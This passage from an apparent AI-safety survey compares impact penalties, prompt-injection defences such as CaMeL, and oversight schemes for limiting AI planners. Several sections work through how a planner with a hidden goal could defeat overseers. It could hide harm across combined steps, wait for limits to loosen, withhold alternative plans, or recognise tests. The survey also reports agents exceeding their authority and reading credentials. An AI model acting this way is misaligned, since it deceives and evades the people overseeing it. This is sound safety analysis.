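The reversibility bonus worked for the vase but not for the boxes. Collecting a coin is irreversible because the coin disappears, so the agent loses the whole bonus with the first coin, and the bonus no longer discourages it from jamming the boxes. The same weakness made the death of one mouse count as much as the extinction of all mice.

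A strict invariant would have been worse for the task than this bonus. Requiring the agent to be able to restore the starting position exactly would have forbidden it to collect any coins, whereas a measure that distinguishes between degrees of change lets it collect every coin in this small world without jamming a box.

The agents with the future-task bonus kept all or nearly all of their task reward because the experimenters chose the bonus strength to ensure it. They tried eight strengths, from 0.3 to 1,000, and used the strongest that still let the agent earn its full reward, or 90 per cent of it for the approximate version. The results therefore show how much damage the bonus prevents when the agent gives up little or no reward, but not how much reward it would have to give up to prevent the remaining damage, such as the one box in three that the approximate version still jammed. The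 experimenters tested the method only in small grids, and their proof that it avoids interference covers only environments where every action has a certain outcome.

### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a much larger test world based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. An agent moves through this world and earns points for building some patterns or removing others. Along the way it can destroy fragile green patterns, which don't affect its reward. Wainwright and Eckersley thought impact measures needed more research before anyone could use them in a large, changing world.

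In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested attainable utility preservation in SafeLife. Alex Turner had earlier defended this measure against Rohin Shah's objections. It penalises any action that increases or reduces the agent's ability to pursue other goals, compared with doing nothing.

In symbols, the agent's reward for taking action a in state s is

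R(s, a) − (λ/n) Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

where R is the reward for the task, Qᵢ is how well the agent could then do at the i-th of n other goals, ∅ means doing nothing, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. To the experimenters' surprise, a single other goal was enough. A program produced that goal from random exploration, and nobody told it that the green patterns mattered.

They compared the penalised agent with one that used the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

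| Task | Reward, compared with no penalty | Side effects, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | Higher | 28% |
| Remove patterns | About the same | About 75% |
| Build patterns among more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |

In the third task, the penalised agent also took about 780 steps per attempt, while the unpenalised agent took 472. Results varied between randomly generated worlds. In another set of runs on the first task, an agent with the same settings earned 98 per cent of the reward with just over half the side effects.

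A constraint can improve an agent's performance, but not if the agent always finds the best possible plan, since it then gains nothing from having fewer plans to choose from. Wainwright and Eckersley had speculated that avoiding side effects must make an agent worse at its task. Turner and colleagues accept that this may be true of perfect agents, but they suspect that the penalty happened to guide their own agents, which were still learning, in a useful direction. If so, we should not expect the same gain from a planner that is already very good at finding plans.

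With a stronger penalty, the agent first became more cautious and then stopped moving altogether. This is another case of the empty plan, even though the agent had learned to do the task well under a weaker penalty.

The experimenters also penalised every difference from the starting state. That agent did less damage than the one with the subtler penalty in two of the three tasks where nothing appears at random, but it consistently earned less reward. When new cells appeared at random, it usually earned nothing and wandered about, because the world kept changing whatever it did. This crude penalty reduced reward much more than the subtler one, which let the agent move a crate and put it back.

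These results come mostly from agents tested in the worlds they had trained in. Turner and colleagues had not yet tried the suite's harder navigation tasks or worlds where the agent can't see everything relevant. They also warn that an agent can still make serious mistakes while it is learning.

### What later work found

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, returned to worlds small enough to calculate exactly. They let an agent act for ten steps, then gave it a new goal and calculated how well it could still do. In the world with the box, the penalised agent did better than an ordinary one on 78 per cent of 1,000 random goals. In a world where the agent might bump into a person walking back and forth, it did better on only 49 per cent, and the researchers weren't sure why. They added that describing a cautious motive does not show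 how to train an AI to have it.

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, list familiar difficulties, such as cases where doing nothing is dangerous, agents that undo their own good work, and adjustments to the penalty's strength that can skip the safe range. They also describe an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. If one process releases ten kilograms of oxygen and another releases one kilogram of poison for the same amount of product, the AI will choose the poison. Strengthening the penalty doesn't help until it is strong enough to make the AI close the plant, and a fixed limit of five kilograms would forbid the oxygen and allow the poison.

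Safety constraints may also reduce performance more as AI improves. An agent that can predict the distant effects of ordinary movement incurs a large penalty for them, while a less capable agent would not notice them. The small performance losses in SafeLife may therefore partly reflect how little its agents could foresee.

Another problem arises when an agent calculates the effects of each action by assuming that it will do nothing afterwards, because it then can't allow for its own next move. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that considers jumping but can't plan its landing.

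Naiff and Goel describe a way around some of these penalties. An agent penalized for increasing its own power can build a second agent and let that one gain the power. This doesn't avoid a penalty for losing abilities, since the first agent would still have lost them.

In *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025), Osogami says impact measures still apply only to fairly simple environments such as gridworlds, because they require someone to observe the state of the world. He proposes limiting how many actions an agent may take in a row without supervision, since people can count actions even when they can't see all the actions' effects.

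### Restricting what a language model can act on

Language-model agents read emails and web pages, and anyone can hide instructions in these. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, limits the influence of such text by splitting the agent in two. One model receives only the user's request and writes a program of actions. A second model reads the untrusted text but cannot use any tools. Software outside both models runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and can block an action that breaks a rule. If a user asks the agent to send a colleague a summary of meeting notes, the first model finishes the program before the agent opens the notes, so nothing in them can add a step.

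In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) describe the loss in completed tasks from using CaMeL as comparatively modest on AgentDojo, a standard test. *AgentDojo* (2024) consists of 97 everyday tasks, such as counting the day's appointments, and 70 tools for doing them. Peters-Gill and colleagues then extended CaMeL to teams of agents and tried it with five language models. The extended version reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 12.9 per cent to zero. It also reduced the number of tasks completed, but the loss tended to be smaller for more capable models and was modest for the strongest.

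Lindner and colleagues expect the opposite from impact penalties. The reason may be that a better model writes better programs within the restriction, whereas a better forecaster finds more effects to penalize.

Other defences vary widely in how many AgentDojo tasks they let an agent complete. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) gives results for a 2024 version of GPT-4o under attack. The model completed 61 per cent of tasks with no defence, 32 per cent with a detector that looks for hidden instructions, and 70 per cent when the experimenters repeated the user's request after the untrusted text. The test itself caused some of the failures, because the attack had overwritten information that the agent needed, such as the contents of a bill.

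A defence can thus offset the usefulness it loses by preventing attacks from disrupting the work. But CaMeL's modest loss of usefulness may not apply to the invariants considered here. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran it without any rules against particular actions, such as a spending limit, because the results would have depended on which rules they chose.

CaMeL also trusts the model that writes the program. This makes sense when the danger is a stranger's email, but a planner with a hidden goal would write the program itself. Rules applied when the program acts could still constrain that planner, but the experiment left them out. Protecting each agent separately also failed to protect a team of agents, much as limiting each plan separately does not limit the plans' combined effect.

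The constraints would probably limit an agent more in research than in handling appointments. A program can contain branches for different results, but somebody has to think of them first. In the long projects that Gillen and Barnett describe, new obstacles appear at every stage, so the agent would have to keep stopping for someone to approve a new program.

### Tasks completed by doing too much

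An agent can finish its task and also do something nobody asked for. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a test of 11 language models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task contains a trap, such as an ambiguous request, a similar-looking wrong target or a chance to do more than the user wanted. A program checks the record of the agent's actions to determine separately whether the agent reached the goal and whether it stayed within its authority.

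In 15.2 per cent of the 2,211 runs, the agent took an unauthorised action that changed something. The rate was 38.8 per cent for ambiguous requests and averaged 8.4 per cent for the other traps. It was also about twice as high for tasks that involved several tools and for tasks with interdependent parts, and large plans have many of both.

On these figures, a perfect checker, which stopped exactly the runs with unauthorised actions, would lose at most 15.2 per cent of the tasks. It would lose fewer if some of those runs had failed anyway or if the agents then found an acceptable method. A real checker would also stop some harmless runs by mistake.

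Models that reached their goals about equally often differed by a factor of 4.7 in how often they exceeded their authority. This suggests that many of the unauthorised actions were unnecessary. But the models differ in many other ways, and the experimenters did not impose a constraint on one model and measure how its performance changed.

*VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) gives a useful way to score such a comparison for agents that write software. It separates completed tasks in which the agent caused a particular harm from those in which it did not. For example, if an agent completes 80 tasks out of 100 and causes the harm in 30 of them, its safe success rate is 50 per cent. A constraint that removed all the harm but reduced completed tasks to 60 would lower the usual count by 20 and raise the number of safe completions by 10.

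The usual count of completed tasks is misleading because most tests only check whether the work is finished. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) points out that an agent could destroy the credentials for a company's live systems and still get full marks. *SNARE* (2026), which covers 10,000 runs, describes a request to move an old database to a new format. All four coding agents read the stored credentials directly, although they could have used them without reading them. Part of the apparent loss from safety constraints may therefore be results that people shouldn't have accepted.

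### From small tasks to large plans

In the gridworlds, the designers built in a safe solution. The agent can push the box to the right or walk round the vase. The designers also made sure that the smallest useful plan was smaller than the smallest harmful one. Tests like these can show whether an agent finds a safe plan when one exists, but not whether a safe plan exists for curing a disease.

The designers also chose in advance which harms to count, such as green cells, jammed boxes and unauthorised emails, so they could see when a constraint had failed. The people who wrote CrowdStrike's update had no list of harms to check, and neither would the overseers of a plan that relied on new biology.

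Most of the agents in these experiments had no reason to defeat the constraint. Training in SafeLife rewarded the agent for keeping its penalty low, whereas a planner with a hidden goal would only need its plan to appear harmless. AgentDojo does include attackers, but they can only plant text for the agent to read.

How encouraging the results are depends on the usefulness threshold. If the plans that matter are many modest ones, such as running a clinic's appointments or updating a hospital's software, then constraints that only slightly reduce performance on everyday tasks are direct evidence that some useful work can go ahead. They provide very little evidence about a pivotal act, because the experiments tested nothing on that scale.

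### Testing honest and hostile planners under the same limits

Researchers could test larger plans in a detailed simulation of malaria control. It could, for example, cover fifty districts over ten years and include clinics, budgets, travelers and evolving mosquitoes. The builders should not know beforehand whether any plan within the safety limits can succeed, so that they can't design the simulation to favor one result.

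One AI would try to prevent as many deaths as possible. Another would have secret instructions to cause as much lasting harm as it could while passing the same checks. Overseers who didn't know which was which would limit spending, reach and irreversible actions. The researchers would repeat the experiment with looser and stricter limits, and record how often the honest AI asked people to lift one.

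The results might look like these invented ones, where a single number stands for all three limits.

| Limit on footprint | Deaths the honest planner prevents | Extra deaths the hostile planner causes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | 0% |
| 30 | 25% | 3% |
| 60 | 60% | 40% |
| 100 | 90% | 400% |

If preventing 20 per cent of deaths is enough to matter and a 10 per cent increase in deaths would be a catastrophe, a limit of 30 leaves room for useful plans. If a plan has to prevent half of the deaths to matter, none of the four limits works. The researchers could then repeat the experiment with more capable planners. If the hostile planner's extra deaths at a limit of 30 rose from 3 to 30 per cent, that limit would no longer be safe, however much the honest planner had improved.

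A simulation contains only the dangers programmed into it, so a limit that works there may still fail in the real world. A separate team could reduce this problem by adding new dangers, such as a parasite that resists every drug, after the overseers had set their limits. The researchers could then count how many of these new dangers the limits blocked.

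## Ways to obtain large benefits under strict limits

Even if no fixed limit allows a useful plan and blocks every catastrophic one, overseers may be able to change what the limit applies to. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest keeping an AI's impact low in general and making a narrow exception for the intended benefit, because people can usually describe the good they want more clearly than all the harms they want to avoid.

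### Exempting the AI's message

The simplest exception is for whatever the AI writes. Suppose an AI in a sealed box sends people a plan for controlling malaria. An ordinary impact penalty would count every life the plan saved. Armstrong and Levinstein instead compare a world in which the AI sent the message, O, with a world in which the AI was off and the same message came out anyway:

R = max over w of |P(V_w | X, O) − P(V_w | ¬X, O)|

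When the AI is off, a second system in the box produces a random message, so there is a minute chance that the AI's message appears anyway. The penalty compares a world where the AI is on with one where it is off but the message is the same. People read the same plan in both worlds, so the effects of reading it cancel out. The penalty covers only what the AI does by other means, such as copying itself to another computer.

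This exception recovers any benefit that people can get from written advice, which could be enormous. But Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that it does nothing to make the message safe. A planner with a hidden goal could do harm through its written plans alone.

One proposal reduces the danger by exempting a particular result from the impact limit instead of the whole message. For example, an AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, or a random process picks one if the AI is off. If the chosen stock outperforms all the others, people announce that the advice was good. The AI must then have a low impact compared with a world in which it was off and people made the same announcement. With the AI off, that announcement had a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. The AI can make a lucky outcome likely, but the world afterwards should look like one in which an ordinary investor got lucky.

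The announcement must not become the AI's goal, because the AI might find easier ways to bring it about than giving good advice. Armstrong and Levinstein also want success without the AI not to be too unlikely, which severely restricts what the AI can invent. A random process has about one chance in 10⁶⁰ of writing a particular DNA sequence of 100 letters. A world in which that happened by luck would be so strange that knowing ours resembled it would be little comfort.

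The method is better suited to choosing among things people have already invented. If scientists had designed a thousand malaria vaccines and could afford to test only one, an AI that picked the best could save many lives. An AI with a hidden goal might pick the worst, but it couldn't add a vaccine of its own. The scientists would therefore need to check that every vaccine on the list was safe enough to test, but they wouldn't need to understand the AI's choice. Repeated use weakens this protection, because twenty choices in a row from lists of a thousand allow 10⁶⁰ combinations, too many for anyone to check.

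### Two AIs and an asteroid

Some large benefits need several parts that achieve nothing separately. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine that people want to aim a laser at an asteroid about to hit Earth. A single low-impact AI would not help, because saving the world is a very large impact. So people use two AIs, Alice and Bob. Alice supplies the horizontal coordinate and Bob the vertical one, and each AI's penalty counts only the impact it would have if the other were off.

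Suppose without Bob the laser has a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting, even with the right horizontal coordinate. By Alice's measure, the right answer raises Earth's chance of survival by only 0.0001. The same is true for Bob. Both AIs therefore give the right answer, and together they raise the chance from almost 0 to almost 1.

This works only if neither AI can find out that the other is on. If Alice and Bob were robots that could see each other, each would have to assume that the other was off while watching it move about. Armstrong and Levinstein say that their behaviour would then be undefined.

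One idea is to let each AI learn a general concept of low impact and build a robot that follows it. But the rule "if the other AI is off, do nothing, and if it is on, start a nuclear war" would fit, because it has no impact when the other AI is off. The researchers who considered this idea wanted to exclude such rules as unnatural, but found no easy way to define what makes a rule unnatural.

Armstrong and Levinstein raise another objection that applies to all these exceptions. The AI calculates its own penalty from its probability estimates. If it changed the part of itself that makes those estimates, or the data that part receives, the penalty might no longer measure its impact. An AI whose goal was low impact would have a reason not to do this, but they are not fully reassured.

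The penalty may not deter an AI with a hidden goal. In the asteroid case, people would still have some protection, because each AI can print only one number and astronomers could calculate where the laser would point. People could not make a similar check on two halves of a treatment that only the AIs understood.

### A predictor that gives advice

People could also take all the actions themselves and use AI only to predict. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a system, called Scientist AI. One part generates theories that might explain the available data, and another uses those theories to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. The system is meant to have no preference about what happens in the world. LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, explains the motive for this design in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*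 (2026). Yoshua Bengio's team there worries that AI trained to imitate people and achieve results may acquire goals nobody intended.

Scientist AI would therefore treat most writing as evidence about the writer. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company that says its product is safe. The training data would record that the company said this, and the system would have to estimate separately whether the product was safe.

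In research, the system would suggest experiments for people to carry out, favouring those likely to settle which theory is right. Suppose malaria is rising in a district, either because mosquitoes have become resistant to the insecticide or because people have stopped using their nets, and the two explanations are equally likely. A laboratory test of the mosquitoes comes out positive 90 per cent of the time if they are resistant and 10 per cent of the time if they are not. On average it provides about 0.53 bits of information, where one bit would settle the question. A survey with chances of 60 and 40 per cent would provide only about 0.03 bits, so the system would suggest the laboratory test.

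Such a system could contribute to almost any benefit of research while taking very few actions itself. It could also check other AI systems by estimating how likely their proposed actions are to cause harm. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* reports that LawZero's immediate goal is to build such a safeguard for existing models.

However, predictions can affect what they predict. If a trusted system predicts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and make it fail. If it predicts that the bank will survive, that may also come true, so the system could be accurate and still determine which outcome occurs. Bengio and colleagues propose to avoid this by asking the system what would happen if nobody saw its answer. A second copy of the system could then predict whether publishing the answer would do harm.

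A greater difficulty is that overseers want plans. Bengio and colleagues accept that some dangers of goal-directed AI could return if people ask the system for a plan, because searching for the plan most likely to succeed is similar to pursuing the goal. Wentworth expects this search to find mostly harmful plans.

### How likely is a dangerous predictor?

The 2025 paper argued that theories with hidden agendas would be improbable because they are more complicated. A theory that needs ten extra bits to describe an agenda starts out 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times less probable than the same theory without one. But a neural network only approximates the calculation, and might itself acquire an agenda.

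Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, deal with the network by proving an upper bound:

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

If all possible predictors are grouped by how well they do in training, R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R is one in a billion and C is a thousand, the bound is one in a million. If C were a billion, the bound would be 1, which guarantees nothing.

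The paper argues that both numbers should be small. A dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and few predictors would do this by accident. Training would not favour them either, because it never rewards a predictor for what happens after people use its answers. The argument is plausible, but it depends on a training process that nobody has fully specified. For example, the paper lists requirements for the step that separates facts from statements but does not provide a program to do it.

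The bound also leaves out honest mistakes, misuse, agents that people build around the predictor, and knowledge that the predictor can't put into words. An honest predictor could get a case like CrowdStrike's faulty update wrong.

Oddly, the rule for withholding answers allows more additional harm the more dangerous the world already is. The system compares the odds of harm if it answers with the odds if it says nothing, and withholds the answer if answering would raise the logarithm of the odds by more than a set amount. An answer that raises the chance of harm from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent increases the logarithm by about 0.69, while one that raises it from 10 to 10.1 per cent increases it by only about 0.01, although both add 0.1 percentage points.

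### Whether people can judge the advice

People can judge a predictor's advice if it is easy to test, like a formal proof or a predicted protein shape. They can also check whether events predicted with 90 per cent probability happen about 90 per cent of the time.

Predictions about rare disasters are much harder to check. Suppose the predictor gives each of a thousand plans a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. If that estimate is right, there is a 99 per cent chance that none of the plans will cause one. If the true risk is ten times as high, the chance is still about 90 per cent. A thousand plans without a catastrophe would therefore be only weak evidence that the predictor isn't underestimating the risk.

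Explanations may help, and Bengio and colleagues want users to be able to question any part of an answer and get more detail. But they expect the most precise answers to generally remain hard to interpret, as an expert's are. For example, a physicist who knows the laws of flowing water may still judge by intuition where a splash will land. Overseers who couldn't follow a four-hundred-page treatment plan may not be able to follow a longer explanation of it either.

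*AI Safety* concludes that Scientist AI needs independent checks and operational controls. Overseers can use a predictor to identify plans that look dangerous, but they still need limits in case the predictor is wrong.

### Dividing a plan into small steps

Drexler's open agencies divide large projects into bounded tasks, each with its own budget and deadline, and people review the results as the work proceeds. This preserves the benefits of any project that does some good at each stage. But reviewers may approve every step of a plan they would have rejected as a whole.

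Suppose a malaria programme has 200 steps, one per district, and each step exactly meets its limits. The overseers would also have set the limits below for a single large plan.

| | Limit on each step | Total after 200 steps | Limit on a single large plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| People affected | 10,000 | 2 million | 1 million |
| Spending | £50,000 | £10 million | £5 million |
| Time needed to undo it | 1 week | 200 weeks, if workers must undo the steps one at a time | 52 weeks |

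Small risks also build up this way under a rule that forbids only steps whose chance of permanent harm is above a cut-off. The obvious remedy is to keep running totals and stop when any total reaches the limit for the whole plan. Here the programme would have to stop after step 52, because undoing any more steps would take over a year.

But limiting the running total also brings back the original objection. If the programme is worth having only when it reaches all 200 districts, the limit rules it out. Dividing the plan into steps helps only if the early steps give people a good reason to allow a larger total than they would have allowed at the start.

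Expanding a programme in steps gives its operators a reason to stop only if harm shows up before the next step. Suppose a programme is meant to reach 200 districts, and any harm takes three months to appear. If it starts in a new district each week, it will reach about twelve more districts before anybody notices harm in the first. Waiting three months after every district would prevent this, but the programme would take fifty years. A compromise is to start with one district and double the number of new districts at each three-month stage. The programme would then reach all 200 in eight stages, or two years, but the last stage would cover 73 districts at once.

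A planner with a hidden goal could wait until the last stage to act on it. It could also design steps that are harmless separately but dangerous together. For example, one step might order an ingredient and another might hire a laboratory. A plan with 200 steps contains 19,900 pairs and about 1.3 million groups of three, so people could not examine every combination.

Drexler would have a varied set of critics compare the plans. If three critics each miss 10 per cent of dangerous plans and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss only one dangerous plan in a thousand. If they are copies of one model with the same blind spot, they may all miss the same 10 per cent, and they might even share the planner's hidden goal.

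Choosing among many plans gives people less control than it seems to. One reader of Drexler's proposal pointed out that picking the best of four billion plans conveys only about 32 bits of information, while a detailed plan contains many thousands, so nearly everything in the chosen plan would still come from the planner. The reader suggested having people compare successive drafts instead, since each comparison can add another bit, though people would still need to recognise the better draft.

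Drexler thinks people could prevent dangerous AI from achieving its goals without building a single AI that dominates the world, though he thinks this may require cooperation that is hard to get.

### Asking people to lift a constraint

Strict limits sometimes block a good plan because it has a side effect that nobody minds. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) describes a robot that has to turn off a switch across a building. It can walk over a carpet and dirty it, or move a box and open a door. Nobody has told it whether any of these is acceptable.

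The robot sorts the building's features into free (it may change them), locked (it may not), and unknown. It must treat unknown features as locked until somebody says otherwise. It must also reach the switch, so standing still doesn't count as a solution. If it has no permitted route, it asks about one feature at a time until it finds one or proves that none exists.

A good order of questions saves people time. Suppose a malaria plan requires permission to enter homes, and also permission either to spray the walls or to hang treated curtains. There is a 50 per cent chance that people will agree to the visits and a 60 per cent chance that they will agree to each of the other two. These are the probabilities in one of Zhang, Durfee and Singh's own examples. If the planner asks about visits first, half the time it learns at once that no plan is possible. Otherwise it asks about spraying, and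 asks about curtains only if people refuse. The expected number of questions is

1 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.4) = 1.7.

A planner that starts with the permission people are most likely to give asks 2.24 questions on average. It may get permission to spray and only then find out that nobody will let it in.

To choose its questions, the planner makes two lists. One contains the sets of permissions that would make a plan possible, which are visits with spraying and visits with curtains. The other contains the smallest sets of refusals that would block every plan. These are a refusal of visits, and a refusal of both spraying and curtains. A question is useful if a yes would remove many of the possible blockages or a no would rule out many of the plans. Asking about visits scores

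0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 2/2 = 0.75,

because a yes removes one of the two blockages and a no rules out both plans. Asking about spraying scores 0.6 × 1/2 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.5, so the planner asks about visits first.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method in small grids with up to 14 carpets in the robot's way. It needed nearly as few questions as the best possible order, which took about 41 seconds per question to calculate with 14 carpets. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, by Zhang, Durfee and Singh, presents an earlier version that also identifies features that aren't worth asking about. For example, if no good route involves moving a particular box, the robot doesn't need to ask whether it may move that box.

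The method avoids part of Shah's three-way conflict because it gives up being value-agnostic only where that matters. People answer a few questions about particular changes instead of writing down everything they value, and every other constraint stays in place.

However, the method assumes that the robot is trying to help, that people understand each feature they are asked about, and that whether one change is acceptable doesn't depend on the other changes. A planner with a hidden goal could exploit all three assumptions.

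Suppose there are fifty ways to control malaria in a region, and three of them require access to a laboratory that handles dangerous viruses. A planner that wants this access could report only those three. Every option people saw would then require the laboratory, and those who refused access would believe they were giving up on malaria control. They could check a reported plan by examining it, but to rule out alternatives they would need a complete list of possible plans, and they depend on the planner for that list.

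The planner could also collect permissions that are dangerous only in combination. If people lift 20 constraints one at a time, they answer only 20 questions but allow more than a million combinations of permissions. Overseers could let each permission expire when the plan ends and ask a separately trained AI to look for plans that don't need it. The second AI would help only if it was honest or at least had no reason to cooperate with the planner.

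### Widening the limits

Overseers could start with very strict limits and relax them as they gain confidence. Some robots already explore in this way. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) describes an explorer that checks it can get back before making a move. It treats one move to the south-east as unsafe, then reconsiders after seeing more of the map. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2020), Wachi and Sui have an agent first expand the area it has certified as safe, then look for the greatest reward within it. They tested this in a simulation of Mars based on real observations of its surface.

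These methods can recover large benefits if the danger comes from unfamiliar surroundings, such as the ground on Mars, which stays the same while a rover studies it. But a planner with hidden goals may behave well only until the limits are loose enough for it to carry out the plan it wants.

Suppose overseers think there is a 10 per cent chance that their planner has a dangerous hidden goal. They approve 300 of its plans and all of them turn out well. If a dangerous planner would have slipped a harmful step into 1 per cent of its plans, the chance of 300 good ones would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. The probability that the planner is dangerous then falls to

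0.1 × 0.05 ÷ (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9) ≈ 0.5 per cent.

But if a dangerous planner would have waited for a higher limit, it would also have produced 300 good plans. So the probability remains 10 per cent, no matter how many good plans the planner produces.

A good record therefore justifies wider limits only if a dangerous planner would probably have spoiled it. Testers can get such evidence by giving the planner what looks like a real chance to do harm and seeing whether it takes it. If a dangerous planner would take each chance 20 per cent of the time, twenty refusals reduce the probability that the planner in the example is dangerous from 10 to about 0.1 per cent. But a dangerous planner that recognised every test would refuse every time. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that AI systems are becoming able to detect evaluations and change their behaviour in response.

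Researchers would have better evidence if they could read the planner's goals from its internal workings. They would have to show that their method finds hidden goals in other models, including goals that someone deliberately trained into a model without telling them.

Overseers can also widen a limit without trusting the planner more. If health workers show in an exercise that they can contain an outbreak in two districts at once, it becomes safer to allow plans that affect two districts. This evidence is about people's ability to recover, so the planner can't fake it by behaving well. But it can't support limits anywhere near wide enough for a pivotal act, because nobody can practise recovering from a mistake that affects the whole world.

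A sensible rule would be to widen a limit only when people could recover from the worst plan the wider limit would allow, and to return to strict limits whenever developers replace or retrain the planner. This would slow developers down, and their rivals might not wait. Overseers would also need a good idea of the worst plan, but they already lack this lower bound on catastrophe.

### Checking a plan against a model of the world

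The most ambitious proposal replaces crude limits with a detailed description of what counts as safe. David Dalrymple described an early version, the open agency architecture, in 2022. He and many colleagues, including Bengio, developed the general idea in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). People and AI systems would build a mathematical model of how actions affect the world and write a specification of the outcomes they will accept. A program called a verifier would then check a proof that a plan meets the specification, or that the chance of failure is below some bound.

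For malaria control, the model might include mosquitoes, parasites, clinics and people's movements. The specification might require that deaths not rise in any district and that any mosquitoes people release die out within two years. Unlike a limit on footprint, this specification can distinguish a campaign that ends malaria from one that spreads it, so it could allow very large plans. Shah's conflict doesn't rule it out because it isn't value-agnostic, but people have to decide in advance which harms matter.

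The planner can have any goal, because the checkers rely on the proof and not on the planner. The proposal resembles the Provability Oracle in this respect, but its theorem is about a plan that people want to carry out. The risk is instead that the model or the specification is wrong.

If the verifier shows that the chance of failure in the model is at most ε, and the model's probability for any outcome of the plan is wrong by at most δ, then

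P(the plan fails in the real world) ≤ ε + δ.

With an ε of one in a million and a δ of 1 per cent, the chance of failure could still be slightly above 1 in 100. Even a perfect proof would not reduce δ. A small average error in the model is also not enough, because a planner with a hidden goal would look for plans about which the model is especially wrong. CrowdStrike's automatic check passed the faulty update because the check relied on a wrong description of the software.

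In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson doubts that anyone can model something as complicated as the effect of a new DNA sequence on the human body well enough for a strong proof, or measure the real world accurately enough to apply one. His objection is most serious for medicine, where many people hope for the largest benefits. It is weaker for a bridge or an electricity grid, because engineers have good models of both and know roughly how large the models' errors are.

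Researchers face a similar problem with much simpler systems. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) considers an agent that has to learn how its surroundings work. The paper describes guaranteed perfect safety as impractical and aims instead for a high probability that the agent stays safe throughout a run of fixed length. Bounding the risk over the whole run at least prevents small risks at each step from adding up unnoticed.

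*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) argues more generally that any program that examines agents and always answers either "safe" or "unsafe" is wrong about some agent. Given such a program f, someone can build an agent h that runs f on h's own code. If f answers "safe", h makes a dangerous request, and if f answers "unsafe", h makes only harmless ones, so f is wrong about h in both cases.

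The theorem is only a limited problem for guaranteed safe AI, because a cautious verifier can reject any agent that comes without a proof of safety. Such a verifier will call h unsafe, and h will then be harmless, so the mistake rules out a useful agent but doesn't cause a catastrophe. The theorem shows that no verifier can accept all the safe agents and reject all the dangerous ones, but it leaves open how many useful agents a cautious verifier would have to reject. That number matters because rejecting every agent is no better than choosing the empty plan.

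In 2024 the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a research programme that Dalrymple designed to build tools of this kind. Bengio joined as scientific director later that year. The programme's intended early uses included electricity grids. Success there would show that the method can allow valuable plans in fields that people already model well, but a cure based on new biology would require a model that doesn't exist yet.

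Bengio and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches. If Scientist AI rated an action too risky, control could pass to a simpler system guaranteed to stay within narrower bounds, an idea they take from Dalrymple's group. People would then need a guarantee only for the simpler system, although they would depend on Scientist AI to detect danger in time.

The proposals differ most in what they leave people to verify.

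| Proposal | Large benefits it could allow | What people must verify |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt the AI's message | Anything people can achieve with written advice | The message itself is safe to follow |
| Exempt a choice from a list | The best of the options people already have | Every option on the list is acceptable |
| Use two AIs that each supply one part | Effects that need both parts, such as deflecting an asteroid | Neither AI can tell that the other is on, and the combined result is safe |
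| Let AI predict while people act | Discoveries from research that people carry out | The predictor is honest, and it is right about rare disasters |
| Divide the plan into reviewed steps | Projects that do some good at each stage | The running totals are acceptable, the steps are safe together, and harm will show up in time |
| Lift constraints on request | Plans that only unimportant constraints block | No plan without the permission is missing from the list, and the permissions are safe together |
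| Widen the limits over time | Larger plans, up to the point where people could no longer recover | A dangerous planner would have failed the tests, or people can recover from the worst plan allowed |
| Check a plan against a specification and a model | Large plans in fields that people can model well | The specification covers the harms that matter, and the model is accurate for this particular plan |
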